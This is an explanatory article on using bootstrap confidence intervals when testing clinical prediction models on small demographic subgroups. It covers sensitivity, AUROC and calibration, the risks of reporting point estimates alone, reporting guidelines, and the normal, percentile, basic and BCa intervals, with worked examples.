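# Bootstrapped confidence intervals for evaluating clinical prediction models on small demographic subgroups

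## What is measured when a clinical prediction model is tested on a subgroup?

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that uses a patient's data to predict the risk of a health outcome. Researchers want to know how well such a model works for patients as a whole, and often for subgroups such as women, people over 75, or patients of a particular race. Many of these subgroups are small, so a performance estimate computed from one of them depends heavily on which patients happened to be in the data. A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate. It is commonly computed with the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the same patients.

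The outcome may already be present (diagnosis) or lie in the future (prognosis). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that a patient with acute COVID-19 will deteriorate, and PREDICT, which estimates five-year survival for women with early breast cancer. Whether the model is a regression equation or a neural network, it takes a patient's data and returns a number between 0 and 1. To act on that number, clinicians choose a decision threshold, and the model flags every patient whose predicted risk reaches it. The threshold should be chosen on medical grounds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant.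 For ADNEX, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour.

### The test set and its subgroups

A clinical prediction model must be tested on patients whose data were not used to build it. Collins and colleagues showed why by repeatedly fitting a mortality model to samples from a trauma trial and scoring each version on the sample used to fit it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, versions built on small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1, while the model built on all 20,207 patients scored 0.815. A test set avoids this inflation because it contains only new patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the evaluator applies the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting, and compares its predictions with what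 happened.

To test a model on a subgroup, the evaluator selects the rows of the test set that share a demographic attribute and recomputes the same metric from those rows alone. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) takes a typical approach, using a threshold of 0.5 for everyone and comparing each subgroup with all the remaining patients.

A single figure for all patients can hide poor performance in a subgroup. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (2016) describes a test of two cardiovascular risk scores, QRISK2 and Framingham, on 1.1 million women. The scores predicted 1% and 3% more events than occurred, which is very good, but the evaluators still repeated the test by age group. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of deaths in intensive care, found that summaries by a single attribute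 can also conceal quite different error rates in groups defined by combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance.

Combining attributes quickly shrinks the groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for subgroup audits of clinical risk models, has 78 subgroups with a median size of 308 test patients. Fifty-four have fewer than 500, and the smallest (Black and uninsured) has 30. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) uses census data to make the same point. Non-Hispanic African American men between 39 and 52 are about 1.3% of the US population, so a representative study of a few thousand people would include a few dozen of them at most.

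In an invented test set of 5,000 patients, 400 had the event, meaning the outcome that the model predicts. One subgroup had 150 patients and 12 events, and the model flagged 9 of them. The other 4,850 patients had 388 events, and the model flagged 310 of them. The event rate is 8% in both groups, so the subgroup has fewer events only because it is smaller.

### The metrics and their denominators

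Once a threshold is set, each test patient is a true positive (flagged, had the event), false positive (flagged, no event), false negative (not flagged, had the event) or true negative (not flagged, no event). Van Calster and colleagues report 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives for ADNEX on 894 women at the 10% threshold. Three common metrics are ratios of these counts.

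$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{414}{434}=95.4\%$$

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}=\frac{164}{460}=35.7\%$$

$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=\frac{414}{578}=71.6\%$$

Positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who have the event, so a clinician can use it when the model flags a patient. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows at that point. Positive predictive value also rises with the event rate. A model with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate has a positive predictive value of about 26% in a group where 8% of patients have the event and about 43% in a group where 16% do, even though it flags the same proportion of patients with the event, and of patients without it, in both groups.

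AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Pair every patient who had the event with every patient who didn't, and count the share of pairs in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk (a tie counts as half). In symbols, with $n_1$ patients $i$ who had the event, $n_0$ patients $j$ who did not, and predicted risks $s$,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right).$$

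A subgroup's AUROC is calculated only from pairs of patients within the subgroup, so it does not measure whether the model ranks these patients correctly against everyone else.

Measures of ranking also do not depend on the size of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change its AUROC, although no woman would then appear to be at risk of cancer. Calibration does depend on their size, because it is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The crudest check is the observed/expected ratio, the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. ADNEX had a good AUROC of 0.91 but a ratio of 1.23, so 23% more women had malignant tumours than the model predicted. A stricter standard is that among patients with a predicted risk of $x$, a share $x$ have the event, for every value of $x$. Evaluators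 check this by plotting a curve of observed against predicted risk.

Each metric has its own denominator, and in a subgroup some of the denominators are tiny.

| Metric | Denominator | Subgroup of 150 | Other 4,850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | patients with the event | 12 | 388 |
| False positive rate | patients without the event | 138 | 4,462 |
| Positive predictive value | flagged patients | 9 plus false positives | 310 plus false positives |
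| AUROC | pairs, one with and one without the event | 1,656 | 1,731,256 |
| Observed/expected ratio | sum of predicted risks | over 150 patients | over 4,850 patients |

(The 1,656 pairs are less impressive than they look, since every one of them contains one of the same 12 people.)

Subgroup audits commonly report sensitivity because missing a sick patient is the harm people have in mind when they ask whether a model works for a group. Van Calster and colleagues put AUROC, a calibration plot and a measure of clinical benefit in their core set. They would report sensitivity only as a descriptive extra because it ignores how harmful a missed case is relative to a false alarm, which is a fair objection to using it to choose between models. In the invented test set, sensitivity is 9/12 (75%) in the subgroup and 310/388 (79.9%) among the rest, a performance gap of 4.9 percentage points.

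### The estimate, the true value and the interval

The 75% is a point estimate, the single value that this test set gives. It estimates the true value, which is the share of events that the model would flag among all patients of this group in the population where it will be used. No one ever observes the true value. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) links the estimate to the true value by assuming that the test patients are a random sample from the population. This assumption is hard to satisfy. If all 150 patients came from one hospital, an interval computed from them describes patients like that hospital's.

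If the true sensitivity in the subgroup were exactly 80% and we drew many test sets with 12 events each, the model would flag 10 of the 12 patients in about 28% of the test sets, 9 in 24%, 11 in 21%, all 12 in 7%, and 8 or fewer in the remaining fifth or so. No test set would give a sensitivity of exactly 80%, because 80% of 12 is not a whole number. This scatter is sampling noise, variation that comes only from which patients happened to be in the test set. The standard deviation of the measured sensitivity across the test sets is the standard error, here about 11.5 percentage points. In practice the evaluator has one test set and doesn't know the true sensitivity, so they have to estimate the standard error too.

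The standard error shrinks as the test set grows, unlike the spread among patients, which stays the same however many the evaluator collects.

A confidence interval expresses the noise in an estimate as a range. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (2015), following the statistician Jerzy Neyman, defines a 95% confidence interval as the output of a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of producing a range that contains the true value. Some procedures are formulas for a particular metric, while the bootstrap works for nearly any metric. The 95% is a target for both kinds of procedure, and coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval does contain the true value. Coverage falls short when the intervals are too narrow or centred on the wrong value.

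Measuring coverage requires a simulation because the true value is unknown. André and colleagues took the results of real medical-imaging models, fitted a smooth distribution to each, and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, computed an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true value. They treat width as secondary to coverage, because a narrow interval with poor coverage makes people overconfident.

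### What the 95% refers to

Van Calster and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93 for the AUROC of ADNEX. The 95% describes how often intervals computed this way would contain the true value over many studies, if all the method's assumptions hold. It is not the probability that the true AUROC lies between 0.89 and 0.93. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that this particular range either contains the true value or doesn't, so the frequency with which it does is 100% or 0%.

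This distinction can matter when there is earlier evidence. Suppose ten earlier and larger studies had all estimated ADNEX's AUROC at about 0.85. Anyone who knew about them would be unwise to bet at 95% odds that the true value lies between 0.89 and 0.93, even though the interval was calculated correctly, because the method uses only the test set. To attach a probability to the true value, one also needs a prior distribution (a description of which values were plausible beforehand), and the result is then a Bayesian credible interval rather than a confidence interval.

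The misreading is widespread even among people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one of them, Hoekstra and colleagues showed six false statements about a confidence interval to 562 Dutch students and researchers. About 2% rejected all six, and experience hardly helped. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, and 2% may understate how many people understood the idea, because one of the "false" statements, that we can be 95% confident the true mean lies in the interval, is close to how many people learn to phrase it correctly. Still, other surveys found similar problems, so the general finding doesn't depend on this one.

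Because 95% is a long-run rate, an evaluator who computes 95% intervals for 78 subgroups, as many as *KAISEN* has, should expect about four of them to miss their true values even if the method works perfectly, and cannot tell from the intervals which ones do.

### Uncertainty about the model, the patient and the retraining

All of this treats the model as fixed and the test patients as a random sample, so the uncertainty is in the model's measured performance. Two other kinds of uncertainty have similar names and often similar-looking intervals.

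One kind of uncertainty concerns a single patient's predicted risk. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) apply CRASH, a tool for traumatic brain injury, to a hypothetical 54-year-old. The predicted risk of death or severe disability at six months is 0.59, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. That interval reflects the limited data used to develop the model and doesn't depend on whether CRASH was ever tested on new patients. This uncertainty can also differ between demographic groups. The same article cites a study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy in which predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. That is a reason for concern, but it isn't a performance gap, and it doesn't show how many Black patients the model would miss.

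The other concerns what would happen if the developers trained the model again. With new training patients, another random seed or different settings, they would get a somewhat different model with a somewhat different sensitivity. André and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, a property of the whole learning procedure. It matters to someone choosing a method for building models. A hospital that is about to switch on one particular model needs to know about that model. (The two are related, since retraining on new patients also changes the risk that an individual receives, and that instability is what the CRASH interval expresses.)

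The bootstrap is used in all three settings, so they are easy to confuse. To study the uncertainty of a patient's predicted risk, or of the training procedure, researchers resample the development data and build a new model on each resample. To compute a confidence interval for the 75% in the invented subgroup, they keep the model fixed and resample only the test patients.

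## What goes wrong when only point estimates are reported?

Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 80% in both groups of the invented test set, so there is no performance gap to find. The subgroup has 12 events. The model flags 8 or fewer of them in about 21% of test sets, and 11 or 12 of them in about 27%. A count of 8 gives a sensitivity of 66.7% and a count of 11 gives 91.7%, so in about 48% of test sets the subgroup lands more than ten points away from 80%. An apparent gap of that size is close to a coin flip. (This holds the larger group at its true 80%. Its measured sensitivity varies by a couple of points too, and allowing for that brings the chance of an apparent gap above ten points to about 43%.)

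A reader who sees only "67% against 80%" cannot know this. The number of events would be a warning, but authors often leave that out too.

### Acting on a noisy gap

The most obvious mistake is to report a bias that may not exist. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* tested a model that detects obstructive lung disease on chest X-rays and found a sensitivity of 0.74 in men and 0.65 in women. The model therefore appeared to miss the disease about a third more often in affected women than in affected men. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 17 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no gap to one nearly twice as large as measured. The interval is this wide even though the test set had 720 examinations of women with obstruction, 60 times the number of events in the invented subgroup.

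Missing a real harm is harder to notice. In the invented subgroup, the model flagged 9 of 12 events, which gives a measured gap of 4.9 points that an evaluator might reasonably call small. That result is almost as likely when the true sensitivity is 65% (20% of test sets) as when it is 80% (24%), so the evaluator can barely tell from it whether the model misses 20 or 35 of every 100 patients with the event.

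Auditors often set a fixed cut-off and investigate any gap beyond it. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that a fixed cut-off treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They discuss gaps in the share of people who receive a favourable decision, but the argument also applies to sensitivity. Suppose auditors investigate any subgroup whose sensitivity is more than ten percentage points below a comparison group's 80%. With 12 events in the subgroup, they would raise a false alarm in about 21% of test sets when there is no true gap, and miss a true 15-point shortfall in about 35%. With 1,200 events, they would make each mistake in fewer than one test set in a thousand.

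Rankings have the same weakness, with noise in every group on the list. Take two subgroups with 12 events each and true sensitivities of 85% and 75%. The group with the lower true sensitivity comes out ahead in about 19% of test sets and ties in another 17%, so a new sample puts the two in the right order only about 64% of the time. (With more groups, the distance from the highest to the lowest also tends to overstate the true spread.)

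A false alarm about a subgroup becomes harmful when someone changes the model because of it. Suppose a model flags 8 of 12 events in a subgroup, and the hospital lowers the decision threshold for that subgroup. If sensitivity was actually 80% in both the subgroup and the comparison group, the lower threshold creates a gap in the other direction and adds false positives among the subgroup's patients who don't have the event. The change will probably still look like a success, because in a second test set with 12 events, the unchanged model would flag at least 9 about 79% of the time.

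### Small groups that disappear

Because small groups give unstable numbers, evaluators often leave them out or merge them into a catch-all category such as "other" (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*). In the diabetes test set of 5,000 patients that Herlihy and colleagues use, nearly half of the 32 subgroups by gender, age and race or ethnicity have fewer than 25 patients, and only 6 patients are Hispanic women over 80.

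The motive is sound, since a sensitivity computed from six patients, perhaps one or none of whom had the event, would be uninformative. But the overall result can easily hide poor performance in these patients. If the model had missed all 12 of the invented subgroup's events instead of 3, its sensitivity across the whole test set would have been 77.5% rather than 79.8%, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

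Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, turn this into a formula for the worst performance that an overall figure allows. They assume that every error falls in one subgroup, which makes up a share $x$ of the patients:

$$S_{\min}=1-\frac{1-S_{\text{overall}}}{x}$$

Across 27 studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product that reads chest X-rays, average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up 47% of patients on average. Sensitivity depends only on patients with the event. If women made up 47% of those patients too, and sensitivity in men were 100%, sensitivity in women could be as low as 66% without changing the overall 84%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of patients in the datasets that recorded race or ethnicity. For a group with that share of the patients with the event, sensitivity could be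 zero. These are arithmetical limits, and nobody has shown that the product performs near them, but they show how little we can infer from an overall figure about a group that the evaluators never examined.

Merging small groups keeps their patients in the analysis but can hide differences between the groups. If one small group has a true sensitivity of 65% and another of the same size has 95%, a merged "other" category has a sensitivity of 80%, which looks acceptable.

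Some fairness measures have a similar effect because they give small groups less weight. Ferrara and colleagues discuss one, proposed by Kearns and colleagues, that multiplies a group's gap by the group's share of the population. The invented subgroup is 3% of its test set, so a 20-point difference in how often the model flags its patients would count as 0.6 points.

Evaluators can at least be open about what they left out. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* gives results by race and sex, with confidence intervals for AUROC, and restricts its conclusion about equitable performance to subgroups "with sufficient sample sizes for evaluation". Patients in the remaining groups still learn nothing about how well the model works for them. The evaluators could instead publish the counts for those groups with a very wide interval. Readers would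 then see that the data cannot rule out a serious problem, which is more useful than leaving the result out and much less misleading than reporting a percentage alone.

### How often published studies give intervals

The best counts of how often papers omit uncertainty come from medical imaging. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (software that outlines organs or tumours in an image) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a large and selective conference. Two researchers read each paper independently. More than half (54.8%) gave no measure of variability, and one gave confidence intervals. Journal papers may report intervals somewhat more often. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) found them in about 10% of the 3D segmentation papers it surveyed from three imaging journals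 in 2022, although the survey was not exhaustive.

Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the missing confidence intervals. Few papers reported how much scores varied from image to image, so the researchers predicted this variation from each paper's average score, using a curve fitted to data from an earlier competition. For the 77 papers with enough information, the median interval was 0.03 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best method's median lead over the runner-up was 0.01. In 64.9% of these papers, the runner-up's score lay inside the best method's interval.

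That overlap alone doesn't prove that the winner's lead was noise. When two models are tested on the same images, some images are hard for both, so part of the noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by computing, for each paper, the probability that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner, given the reported scores, the test set size and an assumption about how far the two models' results agree. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the 43 classification papers with enough data and in 53% of the 131 segmentation papers. Papers rarely report the agreement between models, so the researchers took it from other datasets, but their conclusion held when they varied that assumption. They also estimated that proving an improvement of 0.01 in accuracy takes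 a test set at least eight times as large as the median of 500 images.

A performance gap between groups of patients is, if anything, harder to measure than these differences between models. Two subgroups have no patients in common, so none of the noise cancels, and the smaller subgroup usually has far fewer than 500 patients.

Reviewers of clinical prediction models have mostly counted how many papers report on subgroups at all. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked at 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None used a fairness metric, a measure designed to quantify unequal treatment of groups, but comparisons of a measure such as AUROC by sex or race were somewhat common. Walston and colleagues collected 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products, and *Machine Learning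 in Palliative Care* covers 121 studies of models for patients with serious illness.

| Review | Studies examined | With confidence intervals | With subgroup performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christodoulou and colleagues, 2024 | 221 segmentation papers | 1 | no count |
| Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025 | 126 classification papers | 12% of those that gave any measure of uncertainty | no count |
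| Rountree and colleagues | 45 risk model papers | no count | none with a fairness metric |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 radiology validation studies | no count | 83 |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 121 studies | no count | 8, including any that only tried to reduce bias |

None of these figures measures the share of subgroup results that come with an interval, which matters most here. The closest evidence is a judgement in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviewed 42 papers that describe 63 fairness metrics and concluded that confidence intervals rarely accompany the metrics, even though the groups are often small and very unequal in size. Rountree and colleagues likewise describe point estimates as the common practice in fairness research. Neither review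 gives a number, but both are consistent with the imaging surveys.

Readers often couldn't work out a rough interval themselves because the studies left out the number of patients. Of the 83 radiology studies that reported subgroup performance, 6 didn't say how many patients were in the subgroups. Of the 67 that reported results by age, 27 didn't give the number of patients in each age group. Results by race or ethnicity were the rarest, appearing in 9 of 545 studies.

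Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies are more likely to report subgroup results. They estimated that the odds rise by 3.9% a year, but the 95% interval runs from a 4.1% fall to a 12.7% rise, which is consistent with both no change and fairly quick improvement.

### What TRIPOD+AI and the FDA ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the main reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models. Its checklist includes reporting performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. An author who reports sensitivity for each ethnic group without confidence intervals is therefore not following the guideline.

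The guideline leaves authors to decide which subgroups count as key, among other things. Matos and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI and two other sets of recommendations address fairness "with caution and minimal specificity", and they attribute this to the lack of an agreed definition of a fairness metric. They would like future metrics to come with uncertainty estimates, from the bootstrap or from a formula where one exists. In imaging, the obstacle may be more basic. Christodoulou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that prediction modellers had guidelines on reporting intervals, but imaging researchers were still unfamiliar with such practices.

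In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. In the passage on labelling, the information that a manufacturer gives to users, the FDA lists metrics such as AUROC, sensitivity and positive predictive value and writes that "All performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals." In the next item, it asks for an "explanation of the device performance across important subgroups" and names sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site and data collection equipment as generally appropriate. Where a device can run at several decision thresholds, the FDA asks for subgroup analysis at each one, as applicable. Although the request for confidence intervals is a separate item, "all" plainly covers subgroup estimates. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the FDA also recommends a statistical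 plan, written in advance, that includes the subgroup analysis. That would make it harder for a company to pick its subgroups after seeing the results.

The FDA describes its 2025 draft guidance as nonbinding recommendations, and every page is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", although André and colleagues write that the agency requires companies to report intervals when they submit AI-enabled devices for approval. In its plan for fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, for documents that it publishes if resources permit. The guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months.

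If the labelling passage is kept, hospitals could read the intervals before they buy a product. Walston and colleagues point out that companies do not have to publish the evidence they submit for approval, so at present hospitals may never see the intervals.

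## How does the bootstrap turn one test set into a mean, a spread and an interval?

To put an interval around the invented subgroup's 75% sensitivity, an evaluator needs to know how much it would vary across many test sets, but they have only one. With access to the whole population, they could draw another 150 patients, apply the model, recompute the sensitivity, and repeat this a few thousand times. The bootstrap runs the same experiment using the test set as a substitute for the population.

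*Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap as a general way to estimate how a statistic would vary, using only one random sample from an unknown distribution. The method replaces the unknown population with one made up only of the $n$ observed patients, each with probability $1/n$. If the real population had exactly this make-up, the bootstrap would give exactly the right answer. In practice it gives an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how closely the test set resembles the population.

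### The algorithm

1. Run the finished model once on all $n$ test patients. For each patient, store the predicted risk, the outcome and the demographic attributes. The model and its predictions stay fixed from here on.
2. Draw $n$ patients at random from the test set, with replacement. This is one resample.
3. Compute the metric on the resample as if it were the test set. The result is a bootstrap replicate, $\hat\theta^*_b$.
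4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ replicates.
5. Take the standard deviation of the replicates as the standard error, and read an interval from their distribution.

In symbols, with $\bar\theta^*$ for the mean of the replicates,

$$\widehat{\text{SE}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\hat\theta^*_b-\bar\theta^*\right)^2}.$$

Because patients are drawn with replacement, a patient can appear in a resample several times or not at all. In a large test set, about 37% of patients are absent from any one resample, 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% three or more times. Without replacement, every resample would contain the same $n$ patients and every replicate would equal the original estimate.

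The size of the resample also affects the width of the interval. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, notes that drawing 200 observations from a sample of 100 can answer a what-if question about a larger study. But an interval from those draws would be too narrow for a study of 100 observations.

The decision threshold normally stays fixed along with the model. An evaluator who chose the threshold using the test set should choose it again in each resample, because the choice depends on which patients are in the set.

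Sensitivity is simple enough to bootstrap by hand. Hold the number of events at 12 in every resample, so that each resample consists of 12 draws from the subgroup's 12 events. Nine of those patients were flagged, so each draw has a 75% chance of being a flagged patient, and the number flagged follows a binomial distribution. It is 9 in about 26% of resamples, 10 in 23%, 8 in 19%, 11 in 13% and 7 in 10%. The standard deviation of the replicates is

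$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{12}}=0.125,$$

or 12.5 percentage points. (The standard error was 11.5 points when we assumed a true sensitivity of 80%. The bootstrap has to use 75%, because that is all the test set offers.) Efron used this kind of yes-or-no data as the simplest example of the method, and noted that it needs no simulation at all.

AUROC has no such shortcut, because the subgroup's 1,656 pairs share the same 12 patients with the event. If the AUROC is 0.80, treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.01. A common approximate formula, which assumes a particular shape for the distribution of predicted risks, gives about 0.08. The bootstrap needs neither assumption. When a resample contains a patient twice, all of that patient's pairs enter twice, so the replicates reflect the overlap between pairs.

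The same code works for any metric computed from a list of patients, such as positive predictive value or a calibration measure. Efron and Gong (1983) described this as substituting computing power for theoretical analysis, but conceded that a good formula-based analysis can be far more efficient when its assumptions hold.

The bootstrap standard error is itself an estimate, and it can be a poor one in a small sample. Efron tested the bootstrap by using it to estimate the typical error of the median of 13 random numbers. The true value was 0.95 on the scale he used. Across 200 simulated samples, the bootstrap estimates averaged 1.01 but had a standard deviation of 0.31, so an estimate from a single sample could easily be a third too high or too low.

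### Four ways to read an interval from the replicates

Write $\hat\theta$ for the original estimate and $q_p$ for the value below which a share $p$ of the replicates fall. The normal interval uses only the standard error:

$$\hat\theta\pm 1.96\,\widehat{\text{SE}}.$$

The percentile interval is the middle 95% of the replicates:

$$\left[\,q_{0.025},\;q_{0.975}\,\right].$$

If the model flags 9 of 12 cases in the test set, it flags 5 or fewer in 1.4% of resamples and 6 or fewer in 5.4%. The 2.5% point therefore falls at 6 of 12, so the lower limit is 50%. The model flags all 12 in 3.2% of resamples, which is more than the 2.5% cut from the top, so the upper limit is 100%. The sensitivity is probably between 50% and 100%.

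The basic interval, which some authors call the reverse percentile interval, is the mirror image of the percentile interval around the original estimate:

$$\left[\,2\hat\theta-q_{0.975},\;2\hat\theta-q_{0.025}\,\right].$$

The basic bootstrap interval assumes that the replicates' scatter around $\hat\theta$ has the same distribution as the estimate's scatter around the true value $\theta$. Under that assumption, if the replicates' upper tail reaches far above $\hat\theta$, the estimate can land far above $\theta$, so the interval should reach further down. This assumption fails for sensitivity because the noise depends on the true value, being large near 50% and vanishing at 100%.

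The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated), which Efron published in 1987, also takes its limits from the sorted replicates but moves the cut points away from 2.5% and 97.5%. It needs two corrections. The first, $z_0$, measures whether the estimate sits in the middle of its own replicates. If $p_0$ is the share of replicates below $\hat\theta$, counting ties as half, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then $z_0=\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$. The second, the acceleration $a$, measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. The usual way to estimate it is to leave out each patient in turn. With $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ for the metric without patient $i$, and $\bar\theta_{(\cdot)}$ for the mean of these values,

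$$a=\frac{\sum_i\left(\bar\theta_{(\cdot)}-\hat\theta_{(i)}\right)^3}{6\left[\sum_i\left(\bar\theta_{(\cdot)}-\hat\theta_{(i)}\right)^2\right]^{3/2}}.$$

The interval then runs from $q_{\alpha_1}$ to $q_{\alpha_2}$, where

$$\alpha_1=\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a(z_0-1.96)}\right),\qquad \alpha_2=\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+1.96}{1-a(z_0+1.96)}\right).$$

If both corrections are zero, this is the percentile interval. For 9 of 12, $z_0$ is about −0.05 and $a$ about −0.06, which moves the cut points to 1.0% and 95.3% and shifts the interval downwards. This is the right direction because estimates are noisier when the true sensitivity is well below 75%, so a sensitivity that low could more easily have produced an observed 75% by luck.

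| Interval | 9 of 12 flagged (75%) | 11 of 12 flagged (91.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.5% to 99.5% | 76.0% to 107.3% |
| Percentile | 50% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| Basic | 50% to 100% | 83.3% to 108.3% |
| BCa | 41.7% to 91.7% | 58.3% to 100% |

The percentile and basic intervals agree at 9 of 12 only because 50% and 100% are equally far from 75%. At 11 of 12, the choice of method changes the lower limit by 25 points. The BCa figures also depend on how ties between the replicates and the estimate are counted. With 12 events, 26% of the replicates tie with the estimate. Hesterberg describes $p_0$ as the share of replicates at or below the estimate, which counts every tie in full and gives a BCa interval of 58.3% to 100% for 9 of 12. Ties hardly matter with continuous metrics and more patients.

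*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports basic bootstrap intervals for sensitivity with limits above 100% and below 0%. The paper audited two models that predict death within a year. Stanford was using or considering them to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want near the end of life. Waiting for deaths would have taken too long, so the auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if the patient died within one or two years, and counted "no" as the event. Among hospital patients over 90, one model flagged 10 of 12 events, and the reported interval runs from 67% to 105%. In a group of primary care patients in their sixties, the other model flagged 1 of 10, with an interval from −13% to 20%. The auditors noted that some limits were impossible. Reflecting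 these two intervals around their estimates gives the percentile versions, about 62% to 100% and 0% to 33%, which contain only possible values.

Hesterberg thinks the basic interval is useful for teaching but advises "don't use it in practice". In André and colleagues' simulations, the basic interval usually had the worst coverage of the three bootstrap types they tested.

The normal interval has a different weakness, because it depends on the scale used to calculate it. In one of Hesterberg's examples, people with high blood pressure were 2.1 times as likely to develop cardiovascular disease as people with low blood pressure. The normal interval for that ratio is 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1 (no difference). If the analyst takes logarithms first and converts back at the end, the interval is about 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1. The percentile interval is 1.31 to 3.70 either way. An analyst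 who uses the normal interval can therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the scale. The percentile interval seems the better default of the two, although it is too narrow in very small samples.

### "Mean and standard deviation over 1,000 bootstraps"

Papers often summarise the replicates this way, for instance as "sensitivity 0.75 ± 0.13 (1,000 bootstraps)". The number after the ± estimates the standard error, and doubling it gives the approximate half-width of a 95% interval.

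The bootstrap standard deviation measures how much the estimated sensitivity varies across resamples, not how much patients vary. Each of the twelve patients in the subgroup who had the event was either flagged (1) or missed (0), and the standard deviation of those ones and zeros is 43 percentage points. The bootstrap standard deviation is 12.5 points, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$. AUROC has no standard deviation between patients, because it can't be calculated for a single patient.

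The mean of the replicates is almost useless as an estimate of performance. The resamples come from the test set, so the replicates centre on or near the test set's own value rather than the true value. If the model did unusually well on these 12 patients by chance, it will do equally well, on average, in the resamples. For sensitivity with 12 events, averaging 1,000 replicates gives 75% again, plus a simulation error of about 0.4 points. For a metric that is biased in small samples, the average is worse than the original estimate because the replicates add the same bias again. Hesterberg's ratio of 2.10 had a bootstrap mean of 2.21, which is a sign of such a bias and not a reason to report 2.21. The evaluator should report the original estimate and use the replicates only for the spread and the interval.

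A worse mistake is to divide the standard deviation of the replicates by $\sqrt{B}$. That standard deviation is already the standard error. People make this mistake because they learn to get a standard error by dividing by the square root of the number of observations, and they treat the 1,000 replicates as observations. Dividing 12.5 by $\sqrt{1000}$ gives 0.4 points and an interval from 74.2% to 75.8%, which is far too narrow for a sensitivity measured on 12 people. With a million replicates, the interval would shrink to a few hundredths of a point. The quotient measures how precisely the simulation has located the mean of the replicates, not the uncertainty in the sensitivity.

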